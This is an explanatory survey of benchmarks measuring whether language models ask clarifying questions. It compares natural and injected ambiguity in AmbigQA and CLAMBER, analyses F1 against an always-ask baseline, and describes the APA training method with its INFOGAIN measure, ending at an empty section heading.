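# Injected and natural ambiguity in tests of whether language models ask clarifying questions

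## What clarification tests measure

A clarification test measures whether a language model asks its user a question when a request is unclear. People often leave out information, and a model that fills the gap wrongly can return a polished answer to the wrong question. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a fixed way of scoring the replies. They differ in where the unclear requests come from. Some use requests that were already unclear when people wrote them for their own purposes (natural ambiguity). Others take clear requests and make them unclear on purpose, by rewording them or deleting information (injected or synthetic ambiguity).

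Suppose someone uploads a table of films and asks, "Do low-budget horror films get worse ratings?" This question, adapted from an example in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), does not define "low-budget", and the result may depend on the threshold. An assistant can make a silent assumption, picking a threshold such as five million dollars and reporting a result without mentioning the choice. It can pick the same threshold and tell the user. Or it can ask a clarifying question about which films count as low-budget.

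*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the behaviour of three research agents in much the same way. These agents are programs that search the web over many steps and write a cited report. After the researchers removed scope, technical terms and preferences from a set of scholarly questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 74 to 93 percent of runs. One agent, built on GPT-5.4, asked for clarification in 18 percent of runs, while the other two asked in about 1 percent or less. In three of four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. This does not show that stating an assumption does harm, because agents may notice mainly the worse gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, where any guess is likely to be wrong. Stating an assumption also lets the user correct it, a benefit that a test counting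 only questions does not measure.

### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The answer could be 4 November 2001, when the film premiered in London, or 16 November, when it reached cinemas.

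An underspecified request lacks information that the model needs to do what the user wants. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a school problem as an example: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The problem doesn't give the starting number. *QuestBench* distinguishes underspecified problems, which have no answer until someone supplies the missing value, from ambiguous requests, which have an answer under each reading. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, makes the same distinction.

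This difference affects scoring. A model can answer the Harry Potter question well without asking anything, by giving both dates and labelling them, and a model that guesses will sometimes give the date the grader had in mind. No numerical answer to the Janet's eggs problem is defensible, and only one question helps. Li and colleagues restricted their benchmark to problems that could be solved once a single missing value was supplied, and had models choose a question from a list, so that a program could mark the choice right or wrong.

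Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench*, each in a complete version and in versions where the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran 20 combinations of model and agent software on every version. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs.

| Unclear part of the task | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
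|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The result in the last row depends on what the test checks. With the constraints missing, agents finished the work in 77.5 percent of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the user had not mentioned. A test that checked only for finished work would have missed these violations. The result in the first row also depends on scoring. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. When the researchers replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions, estimated success with a missing goal rose to 36.6 percent, above the 31.6 percent for an ambiguous goal.

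In practice, the line between missing information and ambiguity is blurred. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides gaps in programming and database tasks and labels each by type. It classes a request to count "quick pit stops" with no time limit as missing information, and "countries in the Middle East" as ambiguity because people disagree on which countries belong. "Low-budget" could fit either type. Breakdowns by type are therefore only roughly comparable across benchmarks.

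### Four abilities

To benefit from asking a clarifying question, a model has to notice the ambiguity, decide to ask, ask about the right thing, and use the answer. A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at another, but few tests score all four.

Models that can recognise an ambiguous question often answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, all from older generations such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 real search questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. These rates somewhat overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and they asked clarifying questions at most about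 5 percent of the time.

A newer model behaved similarly on requests that researchers had deliberately made vague. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged 100 such requests and would have asked a question on at least 96 percent of one kind and on all of the other. Qwen3.5-27B asked on about 2 percent when it wasn't prompted to ask. The human figures are probably high, because the judges saw the complete request next to the vague one and could see what was missing.

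A test that only counts an agent's questions gives credit for unnecessary ones too. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people and answer the agents' questions. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked something in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent, and no other model passed 5 percent. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

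Even a relevant question may not help. In the same benchmark's information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in 10 of 33 cases. *FinInteract* (2026), a test built on ambiguous financial questions, found that among five models, those whose questions most often addressed the right category resolved the ambiguity least often. The task is also hard for people. Two annotators who knew finance resolved 30 percent of a 50-item sample when allowed one yes/no question per item.

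*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures asking separately from answering. It checks whether the information a model has gathered by the end of a conversation determines a single answer, regardless of the answer the model gives, and calls this final sufficiency. The usual measure, final accuracy, can make a model's questions look useful even when it could have answered correctly without them. In the paper's tests on MediQ, a medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60 to 70 percent of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone.

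*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) makes a similar distinction with two ratios, both calculated over the points in a task where the agent asked a question. The first is the share of those points where the question was right. The second is the share where the question was right and the agent then made progress. Neither ratio drops when the agent fails to ask a question it should have asked, so a test also needs to measure missed questions.

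### Precision, recall and the model that always asks

Precision is the share of questions asked that were needed. Recall is the share of needed questions that the model asked. Take ten requests, four of them unclear, and a model that asks on five, three of which are unclear. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

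F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, which is why benchmark builders like it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces five hidden gaps and resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent. The plain average is 44 percent, but F1 is 14.5 percent.

Tests count questions differently. Trinh and colleagues count every question within a task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) counts the tasks in which the agent asked at least once. Under that rule, the agent with 50 questions would not be penalized for the other 46.

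Counting by item makes it easy to work out what a model would score if it asked about everything. Let a test have N items, and let p be the share that are ambiguous. A model that always asks will ask on all pN ambiguous items and miss none, so its recall is 1. It also asks on the (1 − p)N clear items, so its precision is pN/N = p. Therefore:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives 0.67 when half the items are ambiguous (p = 0.5) and 0.33 when one in five is (p = 0.2). *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a single benchmark, has both mixes in different categories.

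No strategy that ignores the content of the requests can be expected to beat always asking. If a share p of the items is ambiguous, a model that asks at random on a share q of them has an expected precision of p and a recall of q. Its F1 is therefore about 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q and is highest when q = 1. On a balanced test, an F1 of 0.60 is below the 0.67 that a model would get by asking every time. If only one item in five is ambiguous, always asking scores 0.33, so an F1 of 0.60 is much better than that baseline. F1 scores from tests with different shares of ambiguous items are therefore hard to compare unless the always-ask score for each test is also reported.

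The formula also shows why a test needs clear requests. If every item is ambiguous, p = 1 and a model that always asks gets a perfect score. The test then doesn't penalize over-asking, which means asking a question when the request, the data or common sense already settles the matter. This matters in practice because a prompt's wording can change how often a model asks about anything. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, instructions that encouraged questions led models to ask many on both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. Stricter instructions reduced the unnecessary questions, and often the necessary ones too. A test with only ambiguous tasks would have scored the encouraging prompt as an improvement, because it would have missed the unnecessary questions.

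### AmbigQA and natural ambiguity

Much of the research on natural ambiguity draws on AmbigQA. People typed its 14,042 questions into Google search, and earlier researchers had paired each with an answer from Wikipedia, assuming that one answer was enough. Min and colleagues hired online workers to search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When workers found more than one, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each answer, so that each version had a single answer. For the development and test portions, two workers did this separately, and a third person checked and combined their lists unless the lists already matched. For the training portion, one worker handled each question.

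The workers found several answers for 51 percent of the development questions, 56 percent of the test questions and 47 percent of the training questions. Min and colleagues attribute the lower training figure to having only one worker per training question, who would have found slightly fewer answers. The measured share of ambiguous questions therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people searched.

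In a sample of 100, the most common source of ambiguity was a reference to an event (39 percent), such as a television wedding that happened once informally and once legally. Other questions were ambiguous because it was unclear which properties to count, or because two people had the same name. The wording often doesn't reveal the ambiguity. The Harry Potter question, for example, seems clear until one reads that the premiere and the general release fell on different days. A classifier that saw only the questions judged their ambiguity correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always choosing the more common label. Reading can reveal the ambiguity, but in Su and Cardie's experiment with AmbigQA, models given relevant Wikipedia passages asked even less often than models without them.

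A model may fail to ask a clarifying question because it lacks the knowledge to notice the ambiguity, not because it judges poorly when to ask. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, so a model that knows only one of the films has no second answer to consider.

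Tang and colleagues also found errors in AmbigQA's labels. The dataset labels "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because the rewritten versions name different years, although "latest" has one answer at any given time. The annotation rules probably contributed, since workers were told to rewrite time-dependent questions for up to three recent events. A model loses marks for answering such a question directly, even though that is a sensible reply.

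Even with better labels, workers could only list the possible readings of a search question; nobody could ask the person who typed it which one they meant. Injected ambiguity avoids this problem because the builder starts with a complete request, and so knows the right answer and can run the same task in a clear and an unclear version. Critics, including Dutta and colleagues, reply that such tests cover too few of the situations in which people and assistants need to talk.

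## CLAMBER: a test collected from existing ambiguous questions

Only part of CLAMBER has injected ambiguity, although Dutta and colleagues cite it as a test of that kind. Zhang and colleagues assembled the benchmark in 2024 from seven datasets that other researchers had made for other purposes. One was AmbigQA, whose questions people had typed into Google. Another asks about things that do not exist. CLAMBER has 12,134 items, each with a request, a label (ambiguous or clear) and, if the request is ambiguous, a clarifying question that would resolve the ambiguity.

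### Three dimensions and eight categories

Zhang and colleagues use "ambiguous" broadly, for any request that a model should ask about before answering. They divide these requests along three dimensions. "Epistemic misalignment" means the request clashes with what the model knows or can infer. "Linguistic ambiguity" means a word or pronoun could refer to more than one thing. "Aleatoric output" means the request is well formed but omits a detail the answer depends on.

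| Dimension | Category | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | An entity the model does not know | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." |
| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | Which rule the worked examples illustrate | Sort sentences by a hidden category, either "human" or "indoor location" |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | A term with several meanings | "Tell me about the source of Nile." (the river or a board game) |
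| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | Whom a pronoun refers to | "When did he land on the moon?" |
| Aleatoric output | Whom | Personal details | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother." |
| Aleatoric output | When | Time | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" |
| Aleatoric output | Where | Place | "Tell me how to reach New York." |
| Aleatoric output | What | Any other detail | "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?" (the actress or the character) |

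The last four categories mix ambiguous and underspecified requests. The World Cup question has a different answer for each tournament, while directions to New York require a starting point.

"Contradiction" is a misleading name. In the example, a sentence about a critic in a restaurant gets an X, and one about a butterfly in a river gets a Y. The model must then mark a sentence about a boar in a theatre. If X stands for humans, the answer is Y; if it stands for indoor places, the answer is X. The two marked sentences fit both rules and don't contradict each other.

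### Which ambiguity people found and which they made

The "unfamiliar" items (1,231) come from ALCUNA, whose makers invented entities by altering the attributes of real ones. Zhang and colleagues labelled questions about invented entities ambiguous and questions about real ones clear, and had GPT-4 write the clarifying questions. One item asks for the latitude of the habitat of "inyidiidae", and the model is expected to ask for more information about the word. The questions about invented entities are manufactured, and arguably not ambiguous at all, because they have no correct answer under any reading. A sensible model might reply that it has never heard of inyidiidae, but the scoring allows only an answer or a clarifying question.

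The 1,200 "contradiction" items come from AmbiTask, whose sorting puzzles have two solutions by design, so this ambiguity is manufactured too. To get clear versions, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the instruction to name the category. At least one of the ambiguous versions seems to be faulty. Its two sentences are supposed to share a category, either "proper noun" or "does not contain a negation", but the first sentence, "The photographer is not in the restaurant", fits neither.

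The 1,736 "lexical" items mix natural and injected ambiguity. Their double meanings come from AmbER, which lists names that several real things share, such as Alcatraz (an island and a band), and from AmbiPun, which lists words used in puns. GPT-4 then wrote the requests, under instructions to make them ambiguous. Some of the requests are strange. One is "What are some common symptoms of someone who is moped?", and its reference clarifying question offers a choice between a gloomy person and a motorbike. Motorbikes don't have symptoms, so a model that asked this clarifying question would be over-asking, but CLAMBER would give it credit.

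The 800 "semantic" items come from AmbiCoref, a set of sentence pairs written to study how people interpret pronouns. One item labelled ambiguous is "Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food". The model must say who asked, and common sense favours Joshua. One item labelled clear is "Matthew made Joshua a square pizza before he submitted the order", where it is at least as hard to tell who "he" is. People may also have little use for clarifying questions about pronouns. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compared people and language models in dialogue, found that people hardly ever asked about unclear references but often asked when they were unsure about the task. Models asked more about references and less about the task.

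The remaining 7,167 items make up the whole "aleatoric output" dimension and come from AmbigQA and Dolly. For AmbigQA questions, Zhang and colleagues kept the existing labels, so a question with several recorded answers counts as ambiguous. They sorted the ambiguous ones into the four categories by hand and reused clarifying questions that other researchers had written. Dolly is a set of instructions that employees of the software company Databricks wrote in 2023 for training language models. The employees wrote them on request, not because they needed the answers.

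These two sources supply 7,167 of CLAMBER's 12,134 items (59 percent) and 3,283 of its 5,782 ambiguous items (57 percent). Both percentages are upper limits on the share of natural ambiguity, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to inject ambiguity into clear instructions from Dolly. They prompted it to judge whether each instruction was ambiguous and, if it was clear, to rewrite it so that it lacked a personal, spatial, temporal or task-related detail. People then checked the results, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the 7,167 items came from Dolly or how many of those GPT-4 rewrote, and the released dataset's description lists no field for an item's source. Injected ambiguity therefore accounts for about two fifths of CLAMBER plus an unknown part of the rest, while AmbigQA's questions are an exception to the critics' description.

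Four language experts checked each item and a fifth settled disagreements. The team discarded items on which the experts could not agree. The experts saw the proposed label before they judged it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the items from scratch. Two of the paper's authors then examined 400 items and judged 92.4 percent of the labels correct. If that rate holds across the whole test, a model with perfect judgement would score about 92 percent.

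### Results for the first five models

Zhang and colleagues used a sample of 3,600 items to test ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Vicuna-13B and three versions of Meta's Llama 2, all released in 2022 or 2023. The basic prompt told the model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question, and to begin with a fixed phrase showing which it was doing. Other prompts added two worked examples, asked the model to reason about the ambiguity first, or did both.

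ChatGPT did best, with an average accuracy of 54.25 percent and an average F1 of 52.77. The other four models averaged between 46 and 52 percent accuracy. The test is balanced, so random guessing would get about 50 percent.

These F1 scores are on a different scale from the always-ask scores worked out earlier. Zhang and colleagues calculate one F1 for the ambiguous items and another for the clear ones, then average them in proportion to the number of items. On a balanced test, a model that always asks gets 0.67 for the ambiguous items and 0 for the clear ones:

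average F1 = 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.33

With the basic prompt, Llama 2 70B came close to this, with an accuracy of 50.37 percent and an F1 of 34.27. It treated nearly every request as ambiguous.

Reasoning before answering raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 54.34 to 57.38 percent and improved Vicuna and Llama 2 70B by three or four points, but the chat version of Llama 2 13B lost more than four points. Two examples without reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy to 51.66 percent, and it needed about twelve examples to do better than with none.

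Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning and examples make smaller models overconfident, but their evidence comes mostly from one model. They measured confidence by how often four sampled responses agreed, and compared it with how often the model was right. With reasoning, the gap widened from 28 to 45 points for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, but it narrowed slightly for the other three smaller models and fell by 13 points for ChatGPT.

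The mix of items affects how to interpret the results by category. Half the items are ambiguous in the first four categories, but only one in five in the last four. The table compares ChatGPT's accuracy, when it reasoned first and saw no examples, with that of a model that always gives the more common verdict.

| Category | ChatGPT | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 55.25% | 50% |
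| Contradiction | 42.48% | 50% |
| Lexical | 74.00% | 50% |
| Semantic | 54.00% | 50% |
| Whom | 64.35% | 80% |
| When | 64.00% | 80% |
| Where | 63.30% | 80% |
| What | 65.70% | 80% |

In the last four categories, ChatGPT beat the other models but was right less often than a model that never asked anything would have been, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as strong there. Words with several meanings were the only category in which ChatGPT did clearly better than a model that gave every question the same verdict.

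ChatGPT did worst on the "contradiction" category. Zhang and colleagues report that 81.97 percent of its errors there were ambiguous items it took for clear ones. With examples and no reasoning, its accuracy was 39 percent on 200 ambiguous and 200 clear items, which makes 244 errors. Since 81.97 percent of 244 is 200, ChatGPT must have missed every ambiguous item. Zhang and colleagues think its training led it to answer whatever it was asked. The items may also have contributed, because they instruct the model to infer the hidden category, which encourages it to answer.

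On the "semantic" items, Llama 2 70B scored 50.00 percent with an F1 of 33.33 in most settings. A model gets both scores only if it gives the same answer on all 400 items.

A second task tested the clarifying questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues scored each question by BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close its meaning is to the reference question's. Three people also judged whether it would help resolve the ambiguity. They found ChatGPT's questions helpful in 50 percent of cases on average and Vicuna's, the next best, in 36 percent. On this task, examples and reasoning did help ChatGPT. Together they raised its rate from 46 percent with the basic prompt to 53 percent.

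BERTScore is a poor measure of clarifying questions when a request is missing several details. In one item, the user wants gift ideas for Mother's Day, and the reference question is about the mother's interests. A question about the budget would be just as useful, but its meaning is further from the reference.

To see what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues took 50 unhelpful questions by ChatGPT from each category and sorted them into four types:

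- **Wrong aspect.** Asked about the seeds of "Dicent canadensis", an invented plant, ChatGPT silently corrected the name to that of a real one, Dicentra canadensis. It then asked whether the user wanted an average mass or the mass of a particular seed.
- **Under-specified.** Asked about "the impact of being thrown", ChatGPT wanted to know in what context. The reference question offers a choice between flying through the air and being confused.
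- **Over-specified.** Asked for the steps to buy new shoes, it replied, "Which specific steps are you referring to?" The request already made that plain, and the reference question asks whether the user will shop online.
- **Generation error.** The output contained no usable question.

In the four "aleatoric output" categories, 52 percent of the failures were questions about the wrong aspect. In the other categories, most failures were too vague or too specific. Some of the verdicts are harsh. For example, asking for context is a reasonable response to a request as odd as the one about being thrown.

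### Later models on CLAMBER

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) tested seven newer models on CLAMBER without special training. Accuracy ranged from 53.14 percent for Qwen3-8B to 62.25 percent for Qwen3-14B. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length, reached 58.16 percent. All seven are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

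Two smaller models trained to ask for clarification did better. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.18 percent accuracy and an F1 of 68.10. ClariLM, an earlier system, scored 64.23 percent accuracy and an F1 of 67.61.

The rise in F1 from ChatGPT's 52.77 to 68.10 is a misleading measure of progress. Yang and colleagues appear to use the ordinary F1 for ambiguous items, since their F1 on another benchmark in the same table is well above accuracy. On that measure, a model that always asks would score 64.5 on the full CLAMBER set, where 5,782 of the 12,134 items (47.7%) are ambiguous. None of the seven untrained models reached that score. The best trained model beat it by less than four points, and its lead would be less than two points if Yang and colleagues used a balanced sample, where always asking scores 66.7. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison with 2024, and the best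 accuracy is now about eight points above that of ChatGPT in its best setting.

Newer models have improved more at choosing what to ask than at deciding whether to ask. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each clarifying question addressed the same kind of missing information as the reference. Qwen3-8B's questions did so in 28 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 61 percent, but the two models differed by only five points in deciding whether to ask.

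Yang and colleagues produced their training data without human labels. Five language models answered the same request, and a program grouped the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the disagreement is the entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

When all five models agree, E is 0. When one dissents, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and E is about 0.50 with natural logarithms. The threshold for treating a request as unclear was 0.45, so one dissenting answer was enough. Because models also disagree when one of them is wrong, a second model judged whether the request lacked information, and a third settled conflicts. A version trained on the disagreement signal alone scored 48.59 percent on CLAMBER, slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing on a balanced test.

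Skill on one clarification test may not carry over to another. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on IN3, a set of vague task instructions, reached 89.81 percent accuracy on IN3's own test items but only 56.00 percent on CLAMBER.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried to recover CLAMBER's categories from models' internal representations. They summarised each model's representation of a request in seven numbers and trained a classifier to sort requests into nine classes. Across eight open models, the average F1 over the classes was 39.44 percent, compared with 36.64 for the best rival method. Weak classifiers may explain the low scores, but overlap between the categories would also lower them. For instance, a question that doesn't specify which World Cup it means could go under "when" or "where".

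### What a single question leaves out

A CLAMBER item ends with the model's first response. Zhang and colleagues provide a reference clarifying question but no user reply, so the test cannot show whether the model would have used an answer to its question, or whether that answer would have improved the result. *ClarifyMT-Bench* and other later benchmarks extend the test over several turns.

The items also come without data. When someone asks an assistant about low-budget horror films in a table, the data may make their meaning clear. It may also add an ambiguity that the wording doesn't reveal, such as two columns that both record a budget. A model tested on CLAMBER gets only the question and at most a short piece of context, so it never has to decide whether to look something up before asking.

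CLAMBER scores all mistakes about whether to ask equally, regardless of their consequences. An unnecessary question counts the same whether it concerns an obvious detail or interrupts hours of work, and a missed question counts the same whether it concerns a board game or a medical dose. The basic prompt also requires the model to either answer or ask, which rules out some good responses. For example, the model gets no credit for giving Argentina's goals at each recent World Cup or for stating which tournament it has assumed.

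These gaps would remain if every item were natural. AmbigQA's questions are real, but they are short factual search queries, and people bring other kinds of work to an assistant. Search itself has also become harder to test with natural questions. The Decoder reported in 2026 on DiscoBench, a test whose builders inject ambiguity into questions that take several searches to answer. The test covered eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. When given no hint that a question might be ambiguous, the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, reached the right final answer 43.1 percent of the time.

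### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

CLAMBER's prompt includes a reminder that the model may ask a clarifying question. Su and Cardie tested models without this reminder in their May 2026 study, which found that models rarely ask about questions they can recognise as ambiguous. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions and 2,460 rewritten versions of the ambiguous ones, each with a single reading. The prompt defined ambiguity when the models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When they simply answered, a separate model, GPT-5 nano, marked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

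The table shows six of the ten models, without any retrieved Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
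| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked a clarifying question about only roughly one in 300. Qwen2.5-14B labeled clear questions as ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones. With clear and ambiguous questions weighted equally, the ten models labeled between 51 and 62 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but it asked slightly more about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

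Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, found the same weakness in three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a score. An ambiguous question got a higher score than a clear one in 50 to 55 percent of pairs, where chance would be 50 percent. Their own method makes small mechanical changes to a question, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and checks whether the model's answers change. On AmbigQA, the corresponding figure for this method was 50 to 63 percent.

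Models' internal states may contain information that doesn't appear in their verdicts. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on these internal states, and the classifiers separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with an average F1 of 78.60 percent. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may have picked up patterns in the dataset that have little to do with how well a model understands the question.

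Wikipedia passages improved models' judgement of ambiguity but made them ask fewer clarifying questions. With ambiguous and unambiguous questions again weighted equally, nine of the ten models in Su and Cardie's study judged ambiguity better with the passages, mainly because they mislabelled fewer unambiguous questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o's rate of this error fell from 62 to 36 percent, although it also recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged both kinds of question better with the passages, but the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent.

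The models also explained ambiguity differently from people. They pointed too often to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to unclear scope. For example, "where" in a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could mean a continent, a front or a single battle.

Part of the gap comes from the set-up. Su and Cardie prompted models for a direct answer, and their scoring did not discourage guessing. CLAMBER's prompt offered a clarifying question as one of two options, and the early Llama models asked one for nearly every query. The asking rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

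Asking a clarifying question would not always have led to a correct answer, either. Without passages, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 55 percent of the questions rewritten to have a single reading, and it got every version right for only 21 percent of the ambiguous questions. For the other 79 percent, the user might have chosen a reading that the model answered incorrectly.

Su and Cardie attribute the lack of clarifying questions to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful and does little to encourage expressions of uncertainty. They propose rewarding clarifying questions directly, but did not train a model to test this.

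## Training a model to ask, and testing it on rewritten questions

Two years before Su and Cardie's proposal, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, trained three small models to ask for clarification by giving them examples to imitate. Dutta and colleagues cite this paper as an example of injected ambiguity, but its main contribution is the training method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), which uses the naturally ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. For three of the five test sets, Kim and colleagues injected ambiguity by having GPT-4o make clear trivia questions vague.

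### How APA works

APA has four stages:

1. The model answers AmbigQA's 10,036 training questions. On a clear question, its answer has to match the recorded one. On an ambiguous question, only a request for clarification counts as correct. APA saves the correct responses for the last stage.
2. The model tries to disambiguate each question it got wrong. A prompt tells it to add details such as a place or a date if the question is ambiguous, and to repeat the question if it is clear. If the added details reduce the model's uncertainty enough, APA treats the question as ambiguous, whatever AmbigQA's label says.
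3. APA pairs each of these questions with a clarification request. One version picks a stock sentence at random, such as "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?" In the other version, the model compares the original question with its own expanded one and writes a request about the difference.
4. The model trains on equal numbers of clarification requests and correct answers. The correct answers are there so that it does not lose the ability to answer clear questions.

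The uncertainty in stage 2 is an entropy, like the one Yang and colleagues used, but calculated over possible next words instead of groups of answers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. The entropy at position i of a question x is

H(x, i) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. It is low when the model is nearly sure what comes next. Kim and colleagues average it over the question's N tokens:

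H(x) = (1/N) Σ H(x, i)

The information gain, which they call INFOGAIN, is the drop in this average from the original question x to the expanded version x′:

INFOGAIN = H(x) − H(x′)

A question counts as ambiguous if the gain is above 0.1.

As an illustration, suppose each word in "Who won the national championship?" is one token, and the entropies of the five words add up to 15.0, an average of 3.0. The model expands the question to "Who won the national championship in golf?", and the two new words have entropies of 1.5 and 1.0. The total is now 17.5 over seven words, an average of 2.5. The gain is the drop in the average, 0.5, so APA treats the question as ambiguous. If the model had only repeated the question, the gain would have been 0.

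Kim and colleagues call this "perceived ambiguity" because it depends on what information the model has. A question about a national championship or a *Jungle Book* film is ambiguous only to a model that has information about more than one. Before training, the three models answered "When did the revolution begin?" with 1917, 1789 and 1775, each assuming a different revolution without stating which.

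*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) objects that a definition of ambiguity tied to one model can label the same question differently when the model changes. The paper calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" counts as ambiguous because the answer is either Tbilisi or Atlanta, while "Where is the Colosseum?" does not because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. The objection would be serious for a benchmark, which needs fixed labels, but it matters less for choosing training examples, since a model cannot ask about a reading it has not learned.

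A bigger weakness is that INFOGAIN measures how predictable a question's wording is, and not how many answers the question has. Predictable words lower the average even if they settle nothing. The model expanded "How many pages in a brave new world?" by adding that this was the 1932 novel by Aldous Huxley, and APA classed the question as ambiguous although AmbigQA labels it clear. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model knew of other works or editions with the same title. Another possible explanation is that "Aldous Huxley" is easy to predict after "Brave New World". (Page counts do vary by edition, so asking would be reasonable here.)

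Even so, INFOGAIN seems to have picked useful examples. Kim and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and four of the test sets to compare it with other ways of choosing among questions that people had labelled ambiguous. Random choice gave F1 scores for detecting ambiguity 3 to 4 points lower than APA's. Choosing the questions with the highest gain came within about 2 to 3 points of APA, and choosing those with the lowest gain did worst. The threshold had little effect at the low end. Llama 2 7B trained on 3,088 examples whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.3, because the number of correct answers available for stage 4 capped the total.

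A simpler signal is the entropy of the model's answer, but it has two known problems. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, show that uncertainty scores mix ambiguity with lack of knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it confidently, which keeps the measured uncertainty low. In Kim and colleagues' tests, INFOGAIN beat answer entropy by 8 to 15 points on every test set with Mistral 7B. With Llama 2 7B, the gap was about one point or less on the three rewritten sets, and 2 and 7 points on the other two.

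### How GPT-4o made clear questions ambiguous

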